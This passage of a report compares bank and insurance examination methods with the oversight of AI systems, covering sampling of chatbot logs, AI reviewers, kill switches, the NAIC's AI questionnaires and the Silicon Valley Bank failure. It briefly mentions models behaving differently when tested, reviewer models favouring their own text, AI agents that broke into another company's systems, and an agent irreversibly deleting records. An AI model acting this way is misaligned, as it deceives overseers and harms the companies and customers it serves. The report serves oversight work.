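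Examiners have to search for such failures deliberately. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling rare but important categories more heavily, and give the example of mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations. In the poisoning case, examiners might first pick out the 20,000 conversations that mention toxic substances. If eight of the ten failures are among them, a random sample of about 6,250 of the 20,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The search would miss the other two failures, perhaps because the user never named the substance.

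Examiners can also send the chatbot dangerous requests themselves, although a model may behave differently when tested. Staff reports and known incidents provide other leads. The random sample still helps check the search, since it may include kinds of failure nobody thought to look for.

An error tolerance of 7% or 10% has little meaning for the worst AI failures. Insurance regulators can tolerate some late letters because each does limited harm. The OCC tells examiners to test for a lower rate when the possible harm is greater. Even if the law allows no violations, examiners have to choose some small rate to test against, because only a review of the whole population can rule out every violation. For the worst AI failures, one confirmed case should be enough to require an investigation, whatever the error rate.

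### Failures that nobody complains about

Market conduct examiners often start with complaints, as California's did. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) suggests that complaints may be a much weaker guide to chatbots. Potts and Sudhof drew 100,000 English-language conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, after removing explicit and adversarial ones. AI models then labeled each conversation using definitions the researchers had developed after reading transcripts themselves.

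The labels marked a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Sometimes the chatbot confidently gave a false answer and the user accepted it. In other cases it answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant, or the user left. A monitoring system that relied on complaints, corrections and signs of frustration would have caught only 12% of the failures.

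Potts and Sudhof tested whether this was still true of newer models by giving four of them 2,000 of the users' requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The test used only single-request conversations, so it could not show whether users would have noticed the problem later. The study also counts as failures many minor disappointments that no regulator would pursue. Even so, examiners who read only the conversations behind complaints would probably get a misleading picture of how a chatbot fails.

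### Where AI records differ from loan files

A loan file is kept so that other people can check the loan, but a chatbot log may contain a user's medical history, a quarrel with a relative or an employer's secrets, written by someone who didn't expect an official to read it. Dubois and colleagues advise filtering out sensitive or identifying information when preparing logs. This protects users but can remove evidence. For example, an examiner can't judge whether a chatbot gave safe advice about medicine if the filter has removed the patient's age and illness. Examiners might keep more of the evidence by reading logs securely on the company's premises, with names removed but relevant facts left in.

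A random sample of a company's stored conversations also leaves out any users who chose not to have theirs stored. WildChat has a similar limit, because its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Their requests may differ from those of people who pay for a private account.

Examiners also depend on what companies retain. California requires insurers to keep enough in each claim file for someone to reconstruct what happened and when, and examiners cited State Farm General three times for failing to do so. If an AI company deletes logs after 30 days, an annual examination can cover only about a twelfth of the year. If it keeps conversations but discards the model version, the company's hidden instructions or the documents the model consulted, an examiner may be unable to explain a bad answer.

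In a simulation in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), the cause of an AI system's failure could be diagnosed 79% of the time with complete logs of the system's inputs and outputs, 37% of the time with partial logs, and never without logs. The exact percentages are specific to the simulation, but a supervisor would clearly have to set record-keeping requirements well before the first examination. If a company gets its AI from a vendor, the contract may need to cover record-keeping too. According to Carlton Fields, regulators in the NAIC's review emphasized that an insurer using a vendor must still give examiners meaningful access to information.

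Researchers commonly remove incomplete runs from the logs before analyzing an AI system, which makes sense if they want to compare models fairly. An examiner should be more careful about removing them, since a run may have stopped halfway because something went wrong.

### One model, many users

A model's flaw can recur for every user who asks the same kind of question, so examiners can learn more from one confirmed failure than from one loan officer's mistake. They can search the logs for similar requests and ask the company to find everyone affected. When examiners find a problem at a bank, the OCC already expects the bank to use its own resources to determine how far the problem extends.

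Shared flaws also make some samples less informative than their size suggests. A random draw from the entire log is still sound, since every conversation has the same chance of selection. But if examiners save time by choosing 30 users and reading ten conversations from each, those users may never have asked the question that triggers the flaw. Finding no problems in these 300 conversations is therefore weaker evidence than finding none in 300 drawn separately from the entire log.

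A clean sample of AI records also goes out of date faster than a clean sample of loans. A bank's loan officers do not all change their judgment overnight, but a developer can replace a model for every user on the same day, and the earlier sample then describes a system no longer in use. Examiners should treat each major version of a model as a separate population, much as the OCC's examiners may limit a sample to loans made since the bank changed its controls.

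A model may also answer the same request correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Potts and Sudhof note that some variation remains even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make outputs as predictable as possible. An examiner therefore needs the stored answer to know what a customer received, because repeating the request may produce a different one. Examiners can still repeat a request to measure how often the model gets it wrong. If a request produces a dangerous answer once in 20 runs, a single test has a 95% chance of missing it. By the formula above, it takes 59 clean runs to rule out a 5% failure rate for that request with 95% confidence.

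### AI as the reviewer

Human reviewers can't read logs on this scale, and they may not understand what they do read. Potts and Sudhof found that reviewing one transcript thoroughly could take extensive research, for example when a user wanted help with complicated code. They therefore had two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, label 10,000 conversations and compared the results.

When each model worked directly from the transcripts, the two agreed on 86% of the labels for whether and how a conversation had failed. Agreement rose to 94% when they worked from a short summary of signals, such as user frustration, that AI models had already marked in each conversation. Part of that agreement may come from giving both models the same summary, and two models can also agree and both be wrong. The reviewing models were also much more capable than the ones that had produced the conversations, an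 advantage that an examiner of the newest models would not have.

Simple scanners have more obvious weaknesses. Dubois and colleagues searched logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" to measure how often AI agents had refused to attempt computer security exercises. The search found a few refusals, but reading the logs showed that models also refused in many other words. A scanner based on a language model can handle varied wording, but it may report things that are not in the transcript, or favor text written by itself or a similar model. An examiner should therefore hesitate to use a developer's own model to review that developer's logs.

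The remedy is to sample the reviewer's work as well. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people label a varied set of transcripts, including some the scanner flagged and some it passed, without seeing its verdicts. Comparing their labels with the scanner's verdicts gives an estimate of *s*, the share of failures the scanner recognizes, and of how many false alarms to expect. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean conversations will produce about 300 false alarms in a sample of 30,000, all of which people have to read. If the examiners switch to a different model as reviewer, they have to repeat the check.

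Time pressure can push examiners to skip this work. In the summer of 2026, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's AI agents had broken into another company's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the groups had so much material to analyze that they had to delegate substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

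## How examiners test controls, including controls on AI

A sample of files shows how a firm handled past cases. Examiners test the firm's controls, the procedures that are supposed to catch mistakes, to judge how it will handle future cases.

Examiners test controls partly to save time. Suppose a bank makes 1,200 business loans a year of more than $250,000 each, and an examiner needs six hours to reassess one from scratch. Reassessing them all would take 7,200 hours, or more than three and a half years' work for one person. Testing the control that should stop bad loans takes perhaps two weeks.

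Even with unlimited time, examiners would have a reason not to redo the bank's work. Millbrook lends every day and examiners visit for a few weeks a year, so the bank has to catch its own mistakes. But a control only enforces the bank's policy. If the policy is to lend recklessly, the loans will be bad even if every control works, so examiners also read loan files.

### One lending control, step by step

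Before Millbrook pays out a business loan above $250,000, a credit analyst who did not arrange the loan must compare the borrower's stated income with tax records.

The examiners start with a walk-through. They follow one loan from application to payment and ask each employee to demonstrate their work, since people asked to describe it often recite the official procedure from memory. The examiners learn that the payment system will not release the money until an analyst ticks a box. They also learn that a branch manager can mark a loan "urgent", which lets the analyst do the check after payment, although the written policy does not mention this option.

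Next they judge whether the control would work if everybody followed it. The analysts' pay does not depend on how much the bank lends, and the tax records come directly from the tax authority, so a borrower cannot alter them. However, a loan officer could avoid the check by splitting a $400,000 loan into two loans of $200,000, and the urgent route lets the bank release the money before the check is done. If the design were hopeless, the examiners could report that and stop, because there would be little point in testing how closely people follow it.

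The examiners then test whether the control operated throughout the past year. They draw 60 of the 1,200 loans at random and find that analysts checked 57 before payment and three afterwards. That is a failure rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. All three late checks were in August, when one of the two analysts was on leave, so the examiners review all 94 loans from that month and find 31 late checks. They would have missed this problem if they had only watched the analysts work for a day in October.

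A ticked box shows only that somebody clicked it, so the examiners also repeat some of the checks themselves. They take 15 of the 57 loans that passed and compare the incomes with the tax records. In two cases, the borrower earned much less than the figure the analyst had approved. A sample of 15 is too small to estimate the error rate precisely (the interval runs from about 2% to 40%), but two errors are a good reason to talk to the analysts, one of whom had been copying the income from the loan application.

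Millbrook therefore has to close the urgent route, arrange cover for holidays and retrain an analyst. A review of the written policy alone would have found only one of these problems, the risk of split loans.

### When to rely on internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who test a firm's controls and report to its board, not to the managers whose work they test. Suppose Millbrook's auditors tested the same lending control in April, using 40 loans, and found no failures. The examiners have to decide how much of their own work the auditors' test can replace.

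Examiners first find out who sets the chief auditor's pay, whether the head of lending can influence what the auditors test, and whether managers fixed the problems in earlier audit reports. They also consider whether the auditors know enough about lending to recognize a faulty control.

The examiners then re-perform some of the audit. If the auditors looked only for the tick, they would have missed the copied incomes, and the examiners should rely on their own tests. If the auditors went back to the tax records and reached the right answers, the examiners can use the audit as evidence for the spring and spend their time on later months. Even a good audit has limits, because a clean sample of 40 loans rules out only a failure rate above about 7%, and an audit in April could not have found failures that occurred in August.

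In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that companies building the most capable models set up internal audit teams. Schuett argued that these teams could identify ineffective risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. They could, for example, test each month whether the filter meant to block dangerous requests was running on every model in use, which outside testers who see a model only before release cannot do.

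The proposal would give an AI company auditors but not the examiners a bank has, who can check the auditors' work and act if the board ignores it. At an AI developer without a supervisor, a critical audit report might go no further than the board. A future supervisor could save a great deal of work by using such audits, but it would first have to re-perform some of them, as Millbrook's examiners did.

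### Evidence that an AI control works

Examiners can take the same steps with a control on an AI system. In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told state insurance regulators what evidence they might look for. According to minutes published by the NAIC (2026), when Imsirovic asks insurers about AI governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. Most of these answers come in conversation, and Imsirovic has not seen much documentation.

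Better evidence of human oversight would be a case in which a person challenged the system's result, changed it or stopped the process. The reviewer also needs enough information, time and authority to disagree. An adjuster who approves 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the adjuster never rejects one, the model may be very accurate, or the adjuster may be approving recommendations without reading them. Examiners could find out which by planting recommendations with known errors, as they can with chatbot logs.

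Examiners also need evidence that monitoring leads to action. Imsirovic described a dashboard that never changes anything as weak evidence. If a model's accuracy fell in March, examiners should be able to see that the company adjusted a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review.

The evidence has to be more concrete for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps toward a goal and can act on other software. Imsirovic's list includes tested permissions, logs that let the company reconstruct what the system did, a person with authority to override it, and a kill switch that returns the process to a safe state. Stopping a system may not be enough, as Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, explained. An employee can correct the mistake when a chatbot misleads a customer, but an insurer may never recover if an agent irreversibly deletes its claims records to free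 storage space. An examiner could therefore ask the company to run a drill, stopping an agent halfway through a batch of test payments to see whether staff can work out which ones it had sent.

Imsirovic finds that insurers' agentic systems are mostly in early pilots, but developers are quickly building the tools for wider use. The UK's AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England, reviewed more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of use to 65%. The number of servers that let agents make payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

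A system's risks can also change while the model stays the same. In tests of multistep cyberattacks, the institute raised the models' computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes), and performance improved by 59% without retraining. Imsirovic concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. Examiners who ask only for the model's version number would miss a change in its computing budget, tools or permissions. They need to know whether the company also retests the system after those changes.

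### The NAIC's questions about AI

State insurance regulators have begun to put such questions into a standard form. The NAIC's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group proposed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool in the summer of 2025. By August 2026 the group had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, as the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records. It is an optional set of four questionnaires, called exhibits, for use alongside the existing examination handbooks. Version 5.0, which the NAIC presented at the end of August, has this structure:

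| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models it uses in each part of the business, such as underwriting, claims and reserves, with an inventory of the models |
| B | An account of how it governs AI, either as a narrative or as a checklist with references to its own documents |
| C | Details of each high-risk model, including its version, developer, limitations, latest test date and any regulatory action over its use |
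| D | The types of data its models use, such as aerial images, voice recordings or social media, and whether each comes from a vendor |

Regulators can begin with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer makes little use of AI or uses it only for low-risk work. They can also ask fewer questions when an examination covers a single subject.

At Lakeshore, the invented insurer, the loss from wrongly rejected claims was too small to count as material. Exhibit A partly solves this problem by having insurers count models with a direct consumer impact separately from models with a material financial impact. Lakeshore would therefore have to report the claims model even if little of its own money was at stake.

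Exhibit C has a weakness at the same point, because each insurer sets its own criteria for a high-risk model. If Lakeshore rates its claims model "moderate", it might never fill in Exhibit C for that model. Regulators can ask for the company's risk assessment and disagree with it, but only if they know the model exists. Examiners can look for models missing from the inventory, for example by comparing it with invoices from software suppliers or asking claims staff which programs they use.

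Some of the most useful questions are in Exhibit B, where insurers must explain whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who developed it, how they find and resolve errors, and whether they reduced staff when they introduced an AI system. Other questions have become less demanding. A late 2025 draft, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*, required insurers to show how they ensured that staff identified, tracked and addressed complaints resulting from AI. Version 5.0 requires them only to show how they consider such complaints, which a company could do without resolving any.

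The exhibits mostly help with the first half of a control test. Examiners can use an insurer's answers to identify which controls are supposed to exist and to question their design. To learn whether an adjuster actually reviews the model's rejections, they still have to sample files and re-perform some reviews. The exhibits contain no procedure for that, so examiners have to take one from the handbooks or devise their own.

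### Insurers' objections and the pilot

Trade groups criticized the tool heavily, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. In a letter dated December 2, 2025 (NAIC, 2025), the American Council of Life Insurers asked for a targeted, streamlined tool that would avoid unnecessary complexity and protect confidential information. Five days later the working group went through the draft line by line. According to minutes from the NAIC (2026), the council wanted insurers to be able to give approximate counts of their models, because one system may serve several operations. It also wanted to exclude algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions.

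The second request would have removed much of what regulators need to see, because an adjuster who accepts nearly every suggestion from a model gives it almost as much influence as if it decided alone. Version 5.0 keeps these models in by defining direct consumer impact to cover systems that suggest an answer to a person as well as systems that decide on their own, but not systems that only supply information.

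Regulators partly accommodated insurers on other points. They now count generalized linear models, a common statistical method for setting prices, separately from generative AI and other machine learning, so an examiner can set the more familiar models aside. A regulator may accept answers an insurer has already given another state, if they are still current. The instructions for Exhibit B state that its questions create no new requirements for an insurer's AI program. Wisconsin's insurance commissioner, Nathan Houdek, replied in February that the pilot was broad on purpose. Regulators wanted to collect as much information as possible and then use the feedback to narrow the tool, according to NAIC minutes (2026).

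The pilot ran from March to September 2026, although some states were expected to finish later. Ten states had signed up when the NAIC published its plan, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026): Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana later joined, bringing the total to twelve. The states' regulators met nearly every week to compare experiences. Some used the questions in financial or market conduct examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire.

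States could tailor the questions to each insurer by changing them or adding their own, but this makes answers from different states harder to compare. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) points out that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Insurers still have reason to answer carefully. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes a pilot request as, in effect, an early examination that may influence what examiners look at later.

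The pilot is a limited test of whether the tool works. According to the NAIC, its aims were to learn whether the questions help insurers explain their governance and help regulators understand it, to improve the tool, and to identify training needs. The pilot could meet all of these aims without anyone finding a faulty model. A harder test would be to send the questions to insurers whose AI systems have known faults and see whether the answers lead examiners to those faults.

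The timetable set two rounds of public comment for the autumn, then a possible vote on version 7.0 at the NAIC's fall national meeting. That meeting was under way on November 15, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Washington state Insurance Commissioner Kuderer elected chair* (2026). Without a confirmed vote, version 5.0 remains the best guide to what insurers can expect. Even if the NAIC adopted version 7.0, each state could still decide whether to use the tool.

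Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported on November 16 that the insurance department in California, one of the pilot states, was also running its own survey of insurers about their AI systems, governance and vendors. Answers are due by December 30, and the department will use them to decide whether it needs further safeguards or guidance.

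### Model risk management at banks

In supervising AI, bank supervisors started from guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011 on model risk, the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Banks had long used statistical models to predict defaults, value investments and measure risk, and the guidance set out how to control them.

A bank keeps an inventory of its models and their uses. Before the bank relies on a model, people who did not build it validate it by checking that its theory, data and assumptions are sound and that it performs as intended. The validators need enough knowledge to find the model's weaknesses and enough standing to make its owners change it, an arrangement known as effective challenge. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it and compares its predictions with what happened.

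Suppose Millbrook's model predicted that 24 of its 1,200 business borrowers would default in a year, and 42 did. The gap is too large to be ordinary bad luck. Millbrook's validators should ask whether the economy changed, the bank started lending to riskier customers or the model was wrong from the start. Examiners would look at how quickly Millbrook noticed the gap, who investigated it and whether the bank stopped using the model's figures to approve loans. They could do this without building a better model themselves.

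New guidance replaced the 2011 text in April 2026, but it leaves out generative and agentic AI, so banks have detailed guidance only for the older models they understand best. The older methods don't fit the newer systems well. A bank can compare a predicted default with what actually happened, but a customer's question may have many acceptable replies and no later event that shows which was best.

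US examiners may look into all of a national bank's affairs, so they can examine these systems even though the guidance leaves them out. According to reports in June 2026, bank examiners now routinely ask how banks oversee their AI and how they would shut it down. Asking these questions lets supervisors learn what banks are doing before writing standards that might soon be out of date. The disadvantage for banks is that nobody has written down what a good answer is, and two examiners may want different things.

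Questions about shutting down a system are useful only if examiners follow up on the answers. If Millbrook switches off an AI system that screens payments for fraud, it has to hold the payments, let them through unscreened or screen them some other way. Its plan has to cover who will do the work the next morning. Mary Block, a Vermont insurance regulator, compared this kind of planning to preparing for the sudden loss of a key employee.

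### When the company rents the model

Many banks and insurers buy their AI from vendors. They may be able to use the model only through the vendor's software, with no access to its training data or internal workings, and the vendor can change the model without asking them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that insurance regulators want to see training data, validation procedures and change histories. A company that uses a vendor's model may be unable to provide any of these.

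The usual remedy is a better contract. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors wrote in its *Resolution of comments for the consultation on the draft Application Paper* (2025) that insurers should obtain adequate information and reassurance from their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers, for example through contract clauses. But Imsirovic warned that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than controls a company can set up itself. A small insurer has little power to demand either from a large AI company.

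Examiners can still test a lot without seeing inside the model. The 2011 guidance took this approach to purchased models. Banks were to ask vendors for evidence of testing, check the model's results on their own customers, and have a plan in case the vendor withdrew it.

An examiner can begin by checking how the company uses the model. Lakeshore may have bought a program to summarize claims, but busy adjusters may have started using it to decide them. Imsirovic described how this happens gradually, as a pilot succeeds, more people use the tool, and the company never redesigns the process around it. Examiners can find this by watching adjusters work and comparing what they do with the approved use.

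Monitoring can reveal a vendor's unannounced change to a model. Suppose Lakeshore keeps 500 old claims with known correct answers and runs them through the model every week. The model usually gets 20 wrong, but one Monday it gets 45 wrong, too big an increase to attribute to chance. Lakeshore can stop using the model for new claims without knowing what the vendor changed. Examiners can rerun the 500 claims themselves and check what Lakeshore did the last time errors jumped.

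The fallback can be checked with arithmetic too. Suppose the model handles 300 claims a day and, after staff cuts, Lakeshore's adjusters can handle only 80. If the model goes out of service, the backlog grows by 220 claims a day. If adjusters take the oldest claims first, a claim that arrives about two weeks into the outage will wait more than 40 days, longer than California normally allows for a decision. The question about staff reductions in Exhibit B matters because Lakeshore might have an excellent written plan to return to manual review and be unable to carry it out.

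These tests support the argument for examining AI where companies use it. The same model may be low-risk when it drafts marketing emails and high-risk when it rejects medical claims, and only the deployer's records show which it is doing. The deployer is also the company the regulator already has power over, and it remains responsible to its customers no matter who built the model.

The objection is that nobody with similar powers examines the developer. A hundred insurers could each test the same model on their own claims and all miss a flaw that appears only in unusual cases. Each would also see only its own dependence on the vendor. If the model failed, all hundred might need temporary adjusters in the same week, so their fallback plans could fail even if each looked adequate on its own. Examining several insurers at once could expose the shared dependence but would not find the flaw in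 the model.

Under the Bank Service Company Act, US banking agencies can examine how vendors perform certain services for banks, but not the rest of the vendors' business. An NAIC working group has proposed that some vendors of data and models used in decisions affecting consumers should register with insurance regulators. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group*, the aim is to give regulators timely information and set expectations for how vendors govern their products. The law firm Alston & Bird says the registry would not be a licence and insurers would still have to check their vendors themselves.

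Regulators could use registration to learn which insurers share a model and whom to call when it goes wrong. But registration would not involve examining how the model's developer trains its models, protects them from theft or uses its most capable ones internally. An insurer's examiners will rarely come across these activities, which take place at another company and leave little trace in the insurer's files.

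## How findings are rated and escalated

Examiners tell a firm to fix its own faulty controls. If it does not, they apply more pressure, which is called escalation. In banking, most of the early steps are secret and depend on supervisors' judgment. Some of the strongest steps follow automatically when a bank's or an insurer's capital falls below a set level.

### One finding at a bank

Suppose Millbrook, the invented bank, is a national bank supervised by the OCC. Its most serious problem was that its analysts checked borrowers' incomes too late on 31 of the 94 business loans it made in August. An examiner records the problem and the evidence, and the examiner in charge decides whether to raise it. At the exit meeting, the examiners tell Millbrook's managers what they found. The managers can correct factual errors and start fixing problems before the written report arrives.

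If the problem is serious enough, the examiners issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal but non-public finding that management must address. The MRA also goes to Millbrook's directors, so managers cannot hide it from the board. The deadline depends on the repair. Millbrook could close its "urgent" route in a week, but the examiners would need several months of new loans to see whether analysts were checking incomes on time. For more pressing problems, the Federal Reserve issues matters requiring immediate attention (MRIAs).

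An MRA is not a legal order, so if Millbrook ignores it, the OCC has to take a further step. The OCC can skip steps when a problem is urgent.

| Step | Who decides | Timing | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRA | Examiners, after review within the agency | A deadline for each finding | No |
| Rating downgrade | The agency | Usually at the end of an examination cycle | No |
| Informal agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding | The agency and the bank's directors | Dates in the agreement | No |
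| Cease-and-desist order | The agency, with the bank's consent or after a hearing | Hearing normally 30 to 60 days after notice | Normally yes |
| Money penalty | The agency | The bank has 20 days to ask for a hearing | Normally yes |
| Limits on growth | The agency, or the law itself if capital is too low | Until the bank meets the conditions | Yes, if in a formal order |
| Closure | Usually the authority that chartered the bank | Immediate | Yes |

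A court can enforce an order but not an informal agreement such as a memorandum of understanding. An agency can issue a temporary order before any hearing if the bank might become insolvent in the meantime. The statute allows penalties of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, for recklessly unsafe practices that form a pattern or cause more than a minimal loss.

A limit on growth can hurt a large bank far more than a fine. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after scandals that included employees opening accounts without customers' permission. The Fed did not lift the limit until June 2025.

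### How a CAMELS downgrade bites

Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each of the six CAMELS components, then give it a composite rating. Under the current system, they give "special consideration" to management when setting the composite rather than averaging the components, so a bank with healthy finances can still get a composite 3 because it is badly run.

If Millbrook's composite falls from 2 to 3, it loses any right to the 18-month examination cycle, probably pays more for deposit insurance and will find it harder to get a merger approved. If its parent company also owns an investment bank under the 1999 law that requires "well managed" banks, the parent normally has 45 days to sign an agreement with the Federal Reserve to correct the problem. If the problem remains after 180 days, the Federal Reserve can order the parent to sell the bank, or the parent can choose to give up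 the investment bank instead.

Customers and investors are not supposed to learn any of this. CAMELS ratings are "highly confidential", according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). The main argument for secrecy is that news of a downgrade might cause depositors to withdraw their money, turning a problem the bank could have fixed into a failure. Bankers may also speak more openly if they do not expect their answers to be published.

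But secrecy can stop supervisors from acting. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised his bank. When officials were preparing to downgrade Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, they considered removing Becker from the Reserve Bank's board. According to ABA Banking Journal (2023), they decided against it partly because doing so might have revealed confidential findings and signaled that his bank was in decline.

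### One finding at an insurer

At Lakeshore, the invented insurer, examiners found that reserves for water-damage claims were about $7 million too low. Under the NAIC's model law on examinations, the examiner in charge should file a report within 60 days of finishing the work. The state insurance department sends it to Lakeshore, which has up to 30 days to dispute it in writing. The insurance commissioner then has 30 days to adopt the report, send it back for more work or call a hearing.

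If the report shows that Lakeshore has broken the law, the commissioner can order it to correct the violation. Lakeshore's directors must each swear that they have received the report, so none can later say they didn't know about it. The adopted report normally becomes public, but the examiners' separate management letter stays confidential.

If Lakeshore's condition is hazardous, the commissioner can also order it to write less business, raise capital or cut expenses. In most states the commissioner can place it under confidential supervision, in which managers stay in charge but need permission for major transactions. To take over the company, the commissioner normally asks a state court for an order to rehabilitate it or, if it is beyond rescue, liquidate it.

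### When a number forces action

Supervisors have often been slow to act against weak firms, hoping they will recover. Congress responded to the bank and savings-and-loan failures of the 1980s with prompt corrective action, a 1991 law that ties certain supervisory steps to a bank's capital. A bank is undercapitalized if, for example, its total capital is less than 8% of its assets after weighting them for risk.

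Suppose Millbrook has $2 billion in risk-weighted assets and $170 million in capital, a ratio of 8.5%. If it loses $20 million on bad loans, its ratio falls to about 7.5%. It must then submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and its growth is restricted until it recovers. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its total assets or less, the authorities must generally put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless they document why another course would be better.

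State insurance law has a similar system, based on a model law from the NAIC. A formula estimates how much capital each insurer needs, given the risks of its investments and policies, and the result is called the insurer's authorized control level. Suppose Lakeshore's is $98 million. Its $200 million surplus is 204% of that level, just above the first threshold. The examiners' $7 million correction lowers the surplus to $193 million, or 197%, so their finding triggers the first step.

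| Capital as a share of the authorized control level | Lakeshore's capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200% | Below $196 million | The insurer must file a plan, generally within 45 days |
| Below 150% | Below $147 million | The commissioner must also examine the insurer as necessary and order corrections |
| Below 100% | Below $98 million | The commissioner may take control |
| Below 70% | Below $68.6 million | The commissioner must take control, but can wait up to 90 days if a quick recovery is likely |

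Automatic rules make it harder for a firm to lobby for more time and for a supervisor to put off a painful decision. But the rules depend on a number that may be wrong or out of date. If Lakeshore's examiners had missed the low reserves, its reported capital would have stayed above 200% and triggered no action. Millbrook's late income checks would not affect its capital ratio until borrowers stopped paying, perhaps years later.

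Supervisors can act much earlier on their own judgment, but nothing compels them to. A supervisor of AI systems would have to rely on judgment even more, because no measure of an AI system's safety is as widely accepted as a capital ratio.

### Silicon Valley Bank: the record

Both approaches failed at Silicon Valley Bank. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, mostly through deposits from technology companies and their investors. About 94% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, according to Tarullo, compared with about 45% across the industry. The bank put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022.

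On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank on March 10. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review of its own conduct in April, which gives these dates:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 3, 2021 | Gave the bank a composite 2, and a 1 for liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) |
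| November 2, 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity management, two of them MRIAs |
| May 31, 2022 | Issued three MRIAs, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 17, 2022 | Lowered the composite and management ratings from 2 to 3, and liquidity from 1 to 2 |
| November 15, 2022 | Issued an MRA because the bank's interest-rate model was unreliable |
| February 14, 2023 | Used the bank as an example when briefing the Federal Reserve's governors on rising rates |
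| March 10, 2023 | Still had a memorandum of understanding in draft when the bank closed |

When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, excluding four on consumer compliance. Twelve of the 31 were MRIAs, and the oldest finding dated from June 2019. Six concerned liquidity and only one interest rates. About a dozen concerned technology, data and information security, which had little to do with the failure. Supervisors could therefore tell from the number of open findings that the bank was badly run, but not which problem was about to make it fail.

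### What supervisors failed to detect

For years supervisors did not see how risky the bank's deposits were. They gave it the top liquidity rating from 2017 to 2021, largely because it held many bonds it could supposedly sell. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, a single examiner covered interest-rate risk and investments, sometimes along with liquidity and models, in two or three weeks.

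The good ratings also made the mistake harder to discover. Supervisors concentrated on areas with poor ratings or open findings, so they reviewed liquidity and interest rates only lightly. In 2021 the bank moved to a team for institutions with more than $100 billion in assets, and its specialists quickly found basic weaknesses in liquidity management. But to make time for governance and liquidity, that team put off a full interest-rate examination until the third quarter of 2023, and the bank was closed months before then.

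Even the new team mostly criticized how the bank managed its liquidity rather than how little it had. The team's August 2022 letter still described the bank's liquidity buffer as sufficient.

In June 2022, an internal report from another part of the Federal Reserve listed the bank among those with the largest unrealized losses relative to capital, according to *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review. The review could not establish whether or how such reports influenced the bank's supervisors.

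### What they failed to act on

Examiners saw in 2020, 2021 and 2022 that the bank was exceeding its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about it. In April 2022 the bank changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which made the risk look smaller even though the bank had sold no bonds.

The bank did something similar with liquidity. By the end of August 2022 its own stress test showed that it was about $18 billion short of what it might need over 30 days. Since July a rule had required it to hold enough to cover that need, so it was apparently in violation. Supervisors accepted its description of the shortfall as "operational", meaning that it had the bonds but had not arranged enough ways to raise cash against them. In October the bank changed its assumptions again, cutting its estimated need by roughly $13 billion. "A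 redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine," Tarullo writes of the bank's changes to its models. Supervisors knew about the October change and planned to look into it in their 2023 review.

The August 2022 downgrade should have led to a stronger response. It gave the bank's holding company a rating of "Deficient-1" for governance and controls, which created a presumption that supervisors would take at least informal action. They began to plan a memorandum of understanding, which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, two groups of staff in Washington and the California regulator all helped draft. They also considered waiting for the results of further examinations. The bank failed 205 days after the downgrade, before they had finished the memorandum.

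### Why nothing stronger followed

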